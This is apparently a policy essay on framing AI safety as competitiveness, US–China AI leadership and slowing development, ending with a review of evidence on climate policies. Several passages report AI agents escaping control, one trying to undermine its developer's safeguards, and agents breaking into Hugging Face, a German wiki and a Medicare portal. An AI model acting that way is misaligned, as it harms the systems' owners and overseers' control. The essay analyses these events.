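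The missing purpose matters because a subsidised solar farm cuts emissions if its electricity replaces coal power, whatever its owner's motives, but a subsidised data centre doesn't replace a more dangerous one. This objection applies only partly to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit, which would pay for safety research and not for AI in general. Officials would still have to agree on which risks the research should reduce, and the critics disagree about that. The AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025) argues that warnings about human extinction distract from present harms and help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful.

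Applied to AI safety, the critics' case comes down to five mechanisms of dilution, and each would leave traces in the public record.

| Mechanism | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Support for safety becomes conditional on growth | Governments keep the cheap measures and drop the costly ones, even where the costly ones reduce more risk |
| The definition of risk narrows | Official bodies stop working on harms that no customer or security agency will pay to prevent |
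| Beneficiaries shape the rules | Companies that receive public money obtain the definitions, tests or exemptions they asked for |
| Incentives replace limits | Companies or legislators cite incentives as a reason to reject limits, and no limits follow |
| Cooperation with rivals becomes harder to justify | Governments refuse joint safety measures even when these would cost them no advantage |

### Safety on condition

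If safety measures are justified by national competitiveness, a measure that seems to weaken the country loses its justification. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes officials who apply this reasoning to safety rules in general. They believe a country should postpone such rules until it has won the AI race, or "win first, tidy up later", a belief Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

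Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he thinks all three are false. The winner's lead would have to last, rules would have to slow developers down enough to matter, and being first would have to add more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes that a lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. Those figures measure general performance, and the gap could still be larger in a particular skill, such as hacking. But if rivals can copy a dangerous capability within months, a country that hurries to develop it soon faces rivals that have it too. He expects this to make disinformation and cyberattacks worse in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems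 that nobody controls.

His evidence that rules place little burden on companies is more mixed. He relies on the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed environmental standards can prompt innovation worth more than the cost of compliance, and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with helping to create Tesla. On AI, he points out that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. This shows that American developers aren't racing against an unregulated competitor, but also that a safety rule can set a developer back half a year in a contest where Abiri himself measures leads in months.

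Abiri deliberately argues on his opponents' terms by claiming that good rules make a country stronger, which is a competitiveness argument. Framing safety as competitiveness can therefore support binding limits as well as subsidies. But anyone who defends a limit this way has to keep showing that it doesn't hold the country back. If delays like Baidu's turned out to be typical, an official persuaded only by the prospect of national strength would have no reason to keep the rule.

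AI Now gives an early example of government support for AI losing its conditions. President Biden's policy had attached some safeguards to that support. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order and made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Defenders of the frame can point to subsidy conditions that survived industry opposition. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American semiconductor factories, requires recipients to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage, and the Commerce Department added a requirement to provide childcare. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC objected to both, but Kak and West reported in 2024 that its objections had changed neither. The wage rule was in the statute, and unions had campaigned for the act, so a safety condition would probably need similar legal and political support. Defenders can also fairly say that support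 based on moral concern is no more permanent, since it too can disappear after an election.

### What counts as safety

A government that values safety for its commercial or military benefits has a reason to define it by those benefits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have already changed what "safety" means. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism".

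They compare AI with nuclear power. During the Cold War, the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that engineers could estimate how likely a reactor was to kill people, but the public and its representatives had to decide how much of that risk to accept. That decision sets a risk threshold, the level above which someone has to act. Starr recommended a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

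Engineers then write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses the order by using the safety case to set the target. The developer then decides both how much risk is acceptable and whether its model meets the standard.

They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation detects and responds to it. AI companies use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. This can uncover faults, but it can't establish that a model is reliable enough to help choose targets in a war. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no general test for vehicles.

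Rivalry with China is the reason given for accepting weaker tests. Khlaaf and West describe Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to determine how the armed forces should evaluate large AI models. It assessed general capabilities instead of applying established military safety standards, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They expect such haste to produce unreliable systems that enemies can exploit, which would weaken the country the race is meant to strengthen. In Paris, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and, in the same passage, called for "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

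They considered it speculative that a model might try to undermine its developer's safeguards, but the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical concern. Traditional safety engineering had no ready-made tests for it, and companies were right to start building them. Their objection to letting developers set their own thresholds still holds, and is arguably more serious now that the danger is real.

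Customers might broaden the definition again by demanding reliability. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, expects government and business buyers to be more cautious than consumers. But it also warns that consumer markets don't account for harm to third parties, and that governments will struggle to manage the risks of models that developers use only internally. Such models have no outside customers to demand safety.

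### Who writes the rules

A company that receives public money for safety has a strong interest in how officials define safety. In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, some companies that donated computing power could specify which institutions or kinds of research received it. AI Now says the British and American AI safety institutes developed many of their standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Matt Davies, who wrote the British chapter of *AI Nationalism(s)*, warned that Britain's institute could end up providing "voluntary services to large incumbent companies".

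Companies can also use their national importance as a defence. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that Europe needed to compete and opposed strict requirements for general-purpose models, reportedly under pressure from domestic developers such as Mistral. Microsoft bought a minority stake in Mistral in February 2024. In 2025 Google was preparing to argue in an antitrust case that breaking it up would harm national security. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes the subsidised American data-centre boom as "a corporate takeover of state capacity", though it also presents the boom as a sign of what governments could do for the public if they chose to.

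But AI companies didn't need safety subsidies to gain this influence. In 2024 much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers document and review their most advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor that it threatened California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill.

Supporters of green industrial strategy even hoped that solar and battery companies would have this kind of influence. The critics' objection has more force in AI because a safety credit would mostly go to the companies that build the dangerous models. This is closer to paying coal companies for cleaner chimneys than to creating a solar industry. A defender could answer the objection by proposing that the money go to independent researchers and testing firms, provided those firms didn't depend on developers for the rest of their income.

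### Incentives in place of limits

In March 2025, according to Abiri, OpenAI offered the federal government a voluntary partnership on national security in return for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Google asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models, also in the name of national security and innovation. AI Now cites SB 813, a California bill that would have let companies use a safety certification as a defence in lawsuits. The reward for certification would have been an exemption from liability, one of the few penalties developers already face.

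Defenders answer with policy sequencing, in which early incentives make later limits easier to pass. This is convincing only if there is some commitment to the later limits. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests one for AI systems that carry out AI research. Governments would specify in advance when such automation becomes too risky, and would give developers who crossed that threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. A threshold agreed in advance is harder to ignore than a vague promise to regulate later. But crossing it only triggers another incentive, which a company could decline if it found the dangerous research profitable enough.

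The June 2026 restrictions on the most advanced American models are better evidence for the defenders. The Trump administration was enthusiastic about AI as a source of national power, but it still imposed them when its own security seemed at stake.

### Cooperation with rivals

If safety is an advantage over China, sharing it with China looks like a loss. Abiri sees this reasoning in both Washington and Beijing. American officials reject strict international caps because they expect authoritarian competitors to ignore them, while Beijing warns against any framework that might "contain China's AI development". Governments therefore sign statements that commit them to little. Countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain, but by Abiri's account its only firm commitment was to meet again.

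Even statements have since become harder to agree on. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, China was among the backers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the United States refused to join them. The report is a scientific assessment with no binding force, so the United States would have given up little or no technological advantage by endorsing it. That fits the sign in the table, although a government that distrusts international bodies in general might have refused anyway.

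Rivals can cooperate on dangers that threaten them both. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But each could detect most violations by the other, whereas an AI treaty would be much harder to verify because companies can train and copy models inside ordinary commercial data centres.

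### If the alternative is no policy at all

Defenders of the frame answer all five objections by saying that the realistic alternative may be no safety policy. *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Currier, 2026) quotes a New York Times essay by Dean Ball and a co-author. The two, who worked on AI policy under presidents of different parties, call AI an immediate risk to national security and say there are clear steps that both parties could accept. If Congress won't restrict AI companies to protect the public, an appeal to national strength might still produce some safety policy.

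Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a binding limit was without the incentives. Suppose a limit would cut expected harm by 50 per cent, a package of incentives would cut it by 5 per cent, and the two effects add up. If the incentives are certain to pass, they are worth having unless they reduce the limit's chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. A limit with a 2 per cent chance can't lose that much, so the incentives are a gain. But if the limit has a 40 per cent chance and the incentives cut this to 20 per cent, the country gives up an expected 10 per cent reduction in harm to gain a 5 per cent one.

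The reply was more persuasive in early 2025 than it is now. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require safety plans from large developers, and the federal government has restricted some models. In November 2026 a fellow at the AI Now Institute was already discussing priorities for "the New Democratic Congress". A strict federal limit may still be unlikely, but defenders can no longer assume that the alternative to incentives is no action at all.

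### What the frame adds to ordinary deregulation

Some of the critics' evidence would look the same if nobody had promoted AI safety as a competitive advantage. The Trump administration weakened oversight far beyond AI. AI Now lists the dismissal of Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and deep cuts to the federal workforce. An administration with those priorities would probably have repealed Biden's AI order whatever language safety advocates had used.

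Framing safety as competitiveness makes support for it conditional and narrows the definition of risk. An argument based on competitive advantage gives no reason to keep a measure that reduces that advantage, or to study a harm that no customer or security agency wants to prevent. By contrast, a government that simply disliked regulation would cut cheap rules along with expensive ones, and would close a safety body instead of redirecting it towards security. But the framing isn't the only cause of the narrower definition. Developers began writing their own definitions of acceptable risk into voluntary policies in 2023, when governments had given them no thresholds to meet.

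Companies would influence the rules even if safety weren't framed as competitiveness, as SB 1047 showed, though subsidies give them more to lobby for. An incentive doesn't displace a limit that the legislature has already rejected, so the framing does damage only when lawmakers who might have voted for a limit settle for an incentive instead.

How framing safety as competitiveness affects international cooperation depends on the kind of advantage being promised. A company selling safer products doesn't need a foreign enemy, and a country exporting testing services gains from international standards. The argument from national power does depend on a rival, but having a rival need not lower safety standards at home. Starr developed his thresholds for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Americans had to live near the reactors, and they could vote for the politicians who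 decided how safe those reactors had to be.

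## The case that technological leadership is itself the safety policy

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that safer AI would help the United States stay ahead of China. President Trump argues the reverse, that staying ahead will help make AI safe. If he is right, the best safety policy is whatever helps American companies build the most powerful models first, and a rule that slows them may add to the danger even if it prevents some accidents.

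The White House seeks AI leadership through America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. American Global Strategies (2026), a consulting firm that supports the plan, repeats its central claim that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength. The firm adds that if regulation holds back American models while adversaries train theirs freely, American intelligence agencies could miss future threats.

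Trump applied this reasoning to safety in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also suggested that winning would help address the risks. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump later called the industry's fears "a hoax", and that David Sacks told worried companies to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

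Trump didn't explain how winning would reduce the risks. The obvious mechanism is defence, since the country with the best AI should be best at stopping attacks that use AI. But that advantage doesn't help much when the danger comes from the leading country's own models, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei also wants the United States to lead, but he wants to use some of the lead as time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he fears that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

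He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and let outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

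How far the second step can go depends on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much time as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. He would slow down further only if China did too. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

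The argument for using a lead this way has four premises:

1. The United States can get ahead of China in the abilities that matter.
2. The lead lasts long enough to be useful.
3. American developers are more careful with dangerous systems than Chinese developers would be.
4. American developers spend the lead on safety.

Trump's version leaves out the fourth premise. Without it, being ahead may still protect Americans from a foreign power, but it doesn't give anyone more time to make the models safe.

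### A worked example: nine months

Suppose that in January 2028, American companies working at full speed would build an AI that can do all AI research by itself, and that Chinese companies would build one in October. The American lead is nine months. If copying or theft brings the Chinese date forward to April, the lead shrinks to three months. The dates are invented, and the table assumes that an American delay doesn't slow Chinese companies.

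| American delay | American date | China arrives in October | China arrives in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | US leads by 9 months | US leads by 3 months |
| 3 months | April | US leads by 6 months | Level |
| 6 months | July | US leads by 3 months | China leads by 3 months |
| 9 months | October | Level | China leads by 6 months |

With a nine-month lead, American companies could spend six months on safety and still finish three months ahead, but if the lead is really three months, the same delay would put them three months behind. A company that plans to wait until July might discover in May that a theft has shortened its lead, and it couldn't get back the months it had already spent. A cautious government would therefore plan to spend well under nine months on safety.

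A delay also slows down any Chinese company that depends on copying American models, because those models stop improving. The United States therefore loses less of its lead than the table shows.

How the United States gets its lead also matters. If American companies speed up by three months, they reach the dangerous system in October 2027 and lead by a year. Spending the extra three months on safety only brings them back to their original date of January 2028. If export controls instead delay China by three months, American companies can wait three months longer than before, and the dangerous system arrives later for everyone.

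The number of months a real rule would delay AI progress has to be estimated. In November 2026 Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from wide ranges. A nine-month lead would cover both delays, but a three-month lead would cover only the first.

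### How far ahead the United States is

Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's most advanced AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind America's. A month later, Anthropic's paper on the rivalry, *2028* (2026), described the American lead as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In October, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) still described a research lead of a few months. The first premise therefore holds, although the example's figure of nine months is slightly high.

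Bauschard objects that a single figure for a country's lead does not show what it leads in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The relevant gap for a decision about slowing down is in particular dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks faster than defenders can repair them. An average score across many tests could overstate or understate that gap.

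A more basic difficulty is that the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain for safety research is longer than any of these estimates of the lead. To gain that much time, the United States would need either Chinese cooperation or a bigger lead. Anthropic wrote in May that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping Chinese companies from obtaining American chips and copying American models. Lifland thinks even that would be too little. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement.

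### Whether the lead would last

Anthropic describes several ways the lead is already shrinking. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, where export controls on sales don't apply. And they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk, then train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

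A state could catch up even faster by stealing an American model or the methods behind it, which Parrack warns could close most or all of the gap overnight. He also warns that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against state hackers, so he wants them to spend part of any slowdown on security. This would use up some of the lead to protect the rest, and it is probably the easiest kind of safety work to defend to an official who cares only about China.

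He argues that the United States also has an advantage in computing power, which a thief can't get by copying a model. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, an American company whose Chinese rival had caught up could regain a lead of about five months in half a year if it put all its computing power into research.

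This reply depends on China remaining short of chips, and supporters of American leadership disagree about whether and how to ensure that. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that governments can control. American Global Strategies thinks that export controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness", and wants the United States to win through light regulation, innovation and sales abroad. If Washington follows that advice, any new lead will come mostly from American companies going faster, which gave no extra time in the example.

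### Whether the leader is more careful

Anthropic's evidence for the third premise is that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), so anyone can remove the safeguards.

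Anthropic competes with these companies, but the gap in compliance is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, the gap is evidence only that American companies were better at preventing misuse. The worst known failures of control in 2026 happened at an American company. Parrack recounts how OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

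Amodei also wants democracies to lead because the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI for repression at home and military domination abroad. Those are also harms from AI, and someone who gives them great weight may prefer an American lead even if American companies are no more careful than Chinese ones. Bauschard replies that Amodei fears AI systems may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that they will obey whichever government owns them.

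Chinese developers don't necessarily see American companies as more careful. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming ability within a year. Liu wrote that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would continue, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Americans who distrust China have much the same reason to keep developing AI.

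### Whether anyone spends the lead

Critics suspect that a country in a race will always find its lead too short to use. Trump's answer in September, that he wanted to keep the lead as it was, supports them. Companies also have a motive to keep their leads. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower one. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

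The best reply is Amodei's argument that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing either. Today's models can do both, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. If he is right, a company that kept its lead until 2026 and then used it to slow down was acting sensibly.

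There is also some evidence that Anthropic uses its lead for safety. In April 2026 it gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This use of a lead reduced risk without slowing research, and it worked because no attacker yet had an equally good model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

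The delays so far are small. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that maintaining this waiting period throughout the coming acceleration would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks. He also modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, and found that it would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. When one company gives up part of its lead over its American rivals, the US lead over China may not change, because those rivals can continue at full speed.

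A government can also trade its lead for an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But the measures that build the lead can undermine the negotiations. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and China's commerce ministry condemned it (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the link between export controls and safety has made China reluctant to discuss either one separately (The News International, 2026, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*). Bauschard cites a warning that a very large American lead might even provoke China to attack Taiwan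 or sabotage American AI before the advantage became permanent.

To show that the United States had used its lead to slow down for safety work, companies would need to record when each new model was ready for training, release or use in research, and when they went ahead. Every leading American company would have to show a delay, because the fastest one sets the country's pace. They would also have to show what they did with the time, such as finding and fixing a fault that would have remained under the original schedule. A shrinking gap with China would be further evidence, though if Parrack is right about computing power, the United States could slow down without losing ground. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the work. If the lead reached the 12 months that Anthropic thinks possible and companies still said it was too short to let them slow down, the critics' suspicion would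 look correct.

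## What happened to emissions under prices, rules and green industrial strategy

Governments have tried prices, rules and subsidies for more than two decades, so researchers can measure whether green industrial strategy cuts emissions or only builds factories.

Measuring a climate policy's effect on emissions requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policy. A country's power stations might burn less coal because of a carbon tax, or because the winter was warm or a steelworks closed. Economists estimate the counterfactual in different ways, which explains much of their disagreement about how well climate policy has worked.

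### Counting policies

The broadest estimate comes from Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*. They counted 3,917 climate policies that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022, and concluded that without these policies the countries would have emitted 3.1 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2022. The 43 countries produce about four fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

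The method is a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with itself over time:

ln(CO₂ ÷ GDP) = constant + b × number of policies + controls + country effect + year effect + error

The left side is the logarithm of emission intensity. The country effect removes fixed differences between countries, such as Norway's supply of rivers for hydroelectric power, and the year effect removes shocks common to all countries, such as a world recession. The controls cover income per head, the share of services in the economy, imports, the weather and a few other influences. With these accounted for, b shows whether emission intensity fell unusually fast in countries that were adding policies unusually fast.

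The estimate of b is −0.000554, so emission intensity falls by about 5.4 per cent for 100 more policies (e^−0.0554 ≈ 0.946). The standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 8.5 per cent.

Arvanitopoulos and colleagues estimate total avoided emissions by setting the number of policies in their model to zero. China had adopted more than 245 policies by 2022. Since e to the power 0.000554 × 245 is about 1.145, the model implies that China would have emitted 14.5 per cent more without them. Avoided emissions across all 43 countries and 23 years total 27.5 billion tonnes, slightly more than half of it in Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa.

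The regression gives every policy the same weight, so a national carbon tax counts as much as a voluntary scheme. However, countries with more policies also tend to have stricter ones, and a measure of strictness gives a similar result. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causation. A country whose coal industry is already in decline, for example, may find it easy to pass climate laws. But the relationship is slightly stronger when the researchers use the number of policies from three years earlier, as one would expect if the policies came first.

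If 100 new policies cut intensity by 5.4 per cent while the economy grows by 10 per cent, total emissions still rise by 4 per cent. The study's main results also hold for total emissions, but its figure of 3.1 billion tonnes assumes that each economy would have been the same size without its climate policies. That simplification is reasonable for a rule about boilers but less so for industrial policy, which is supposed to make the economy bigger. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China’s GDP growth* calculates that China's economy would have grown by 3.5 per cent in 2025 without its clean-energy industries, instead of 5 per cent. If those industries added that much activity, the study's counterfactual includes emissions that would never have happened, and its estimate of avoided emissions is too high.

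A binding ceiling on emissions may make a government's other climate policies work better. In countries that promised to cut emissions by a given percentage from their 1990 level, 100 policies were associated with about 14 per cent lower emission intensity. The figure was about 7 per cent in countries that promised only to emit less than forecast, or less per unit of output. However, only 5 per cent of the observations come from this second group, and a government that accepts a ceiling may simply be more serious about its other policies.

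### Looking for sudden drops

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked for falls in emissions before looking at policies. They divided the emissions of 41 countries into buildings, electricity, industry and transport, and predicted each from GDP, population, the weather and the country's own trend. An algorithm then tested every country and year for a lasting drop, and kept the drops that stood out against other countries at a similar stage of development.

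This method extends difference-in-differences, which compares the change where a government acted with the change over the same years where none did. Researchers normally choose which policy to test, which favours famous ones. Here the researchers consulted their database of about 1,500 policies only after the algorithm had found the drops in emissions.

The study found 69 drops in emissions. In 63 of these cases, a government had adopted or tightened at least one relevant policy within about two years of the drop. The OECD, which helped with the study, therefore counts 63 successes, while Arvanitopoulos and colleagues count 69 breaks. The drops averaged 19 per cent of the sector's emissions and totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes.

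That total is less than a tenth of 27.5 billion, mostly because the algorithm can't detect gradual change. A drop had to be at least 4.5 to 13 per cent to register. A policy that cut emissions by 1 per cent a year for ten years would leave them almost 10 per cent lower, but no single year would stand out, and the model could treat the decline as part of the country's own trend. Stechemesser and colleagues also controlled for policies that apply across the EU, so much of their effect is missing from the total. The regression on policy numbers does pick up slow declines, but it is also more likely to count declines that had other causes as effects of policy.

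The evidence tying the drops to particular policies is weaker than the evidence that something unusual happened. Spread evenly, 1,500 policies across 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years come to roughly one policy every three years for each sector in each country, so a window a few years wide would often contain one by chance. Six of the drops had no policy near them, so some large falls in emissions have other causes.

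Subject to that caution, the study found that governments had used two or more policies together in 70 per cent of the matched cases, and that most policies did better in combination. Bans on fossil-fuel heating, for example, were associated with a fall of about 32 per cent in emissions from buildings when combined with other measures, and about 13 per cent when used alone. Taxes were the exception, with effects about as large alone as in combination.

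Britain's electricity sector shows why it is hard to credit one policy for a fall in emissions. The government set a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013, and emissions dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier research attributed most of the drop to the price. But over the same period Britain also subsidised renewable power, tightened its air-pollution standards and announced a coal phase-out, all of which put pressure on coal plants too.

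In the power sectors of rich countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in emissions after subsidies alone. In the power sectors of developing countries, subsidies alone accounted for two thirds of the large drops and carbon pricing for none, although pricing made up about 13 per cent of the policies governments had tried there. The number of cases is very small. The pattern fits the theory of policy sequencing, but it could also arise because a carbon price does little where the state sets the price of electricity.

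All these percentages are shares of successes. A widely used policy will appear often among the successes even if it usually fails, so a government can't use these percentages to judge which policy is most likely to work.

Legal Planet's *What policies lead to greenhouse gas emissions declines?* raises a more serious objection on behalf of subsidies. A study that looks for effects within two years will favour carbon prices, because a company can respond to a price by burning gas instead of coal next month. Such a study will hardly detect the effect of a subsidy that makes solar panels cheap over 15 years, or that creates an industry that later lobbies for a carbon tax. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the study could have missed such effects, which researchers still have to measure.

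The two studies also appear to disagree about policy mixes. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues find that countries which concentrate on one type of instrument cut emission intensity faster, and that "economic" instruments do better than regulations or voluntary schemes. But their economic category combines market-based measures with direct public provision, such as infrastructure. Estonia, their example of specialisation in economic instruments, has carbon taxes, guaranteed prices for renewable power and subsidies for electric cars. That combination would count as a mix in the other study. The result could therefore be cited equally well as evidence for carbon taxes or for subsidies.

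### What a carbon price achieves

Economists have evaluated carbon prices far more carefully than most other climate policies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) screened 16,748 studies and combined the 80 that had measured the effect of a carbon price after it was introduced. On average, emissions fell 10.4 per cent below what they would have been without the price. Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduces the average to 6.8 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant for 17 of the 21 pricing schemes.

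The average has some weaknesses. Of the 80 articles, 35 are about China's pilot carbon markets. Nearly half of the studies have a medium or high risk of bias, although excluding them barely changes the average. Most schemes also cover only part of an economy. In the review, the estimated reduction from the EU's carbon market is 7.3 per cent, but the market covers about 38 per cent of European emissions. If the reduction applies only to the emissions covered, it is less than 3 per cent of the European total.

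An earlier review, by Jessica Green in 2021, is often quoted for the much gloomier conclusion that carbon pricing cuts emissions by only 0 to 2 per cent. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats, 2025) reports her figure as 0 to 2 per cent a year. A cut of 1 per cent a year adds up to almost 10 per cent in a decade, so part of the disagreement comes from comparing annual cuts with total cuts.

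The evidence that a higher carbon price achieves more is weaker. Rafaty, Dolphin and Pretis (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and the Elasticity of CO2 Emissions*, studied 39 countries and separated the effect of having a carbon price from the effect of its level. Introducing one reduced the annual growth of emissions by about 1.5 percentage points. Each extra dollar per tonne reduced it by only another 0.03 per cent, and that estimate is very imprecise. They suggest that companies see a new carbon price as a sign of stricter policy to come and start to adjust. If so, even a low price leads owners of polluting plants to expect higher costs, which a subsidy can't do.

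Kohlscheen and colleagues, using data on 121 countries, find that the level of the carbon price has a larger effect. An extra $10 per tonne cuts emissions per head by 1.3 per cent in the short run and 4.6 per cent in the long run. Their estimate may be larger because it includes some of the effect of introducing a price. Rafaty and colleagues warn that this can happen when a study doesn't separate the two effects.

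Governments have rarely set a high carbon price. In 2020, emitters paid less than $10 a tonne for nearly half of the emissions under a carbon price. Rafaty and colleagues conclude that pricing alone would probably not meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement even if the whole world adopted Sweden's rate, then $137 a tonne.

Kohlscheen and colleagues also cite two reviews of carbon pricing. Ellis and co-authors found in 2019 that it had no significant effect on the competitiveness of power and industrial companies in OECD and G20 countries, which undermines the claim that emissions limits ruin industry. Lilliestam and co-authors found in 2021 that there was little evidence it had produced the new technology needed to eliminate emissions, which supports the case for adding industrial policy. Low prices could explain both findings, since they would do little harm to a steelmaker but also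 give it little reason to build a different kind of furnace.

### China's plateau

China is the largest case of green industrial strategy, though it also has carbon markets. Its emissions have been roughly flat or falling since March 2024. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organisation in Finland, estimates these emissions every quarter from official and commercial data. The figures below compare each period with the same period a year earlier.

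| Period | Change in China's CO₂ emissions | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −0.3% | Lower cement emissions outweighed a 0.1% rise from fossil fuels |
| January–March 2026 | +2% | The grid wasted more wind and solar power, and coal filled the gap |
| April–June 2026 | −1% | Oil use fell by 9% in the Hormuz crisis, while coal power rose |
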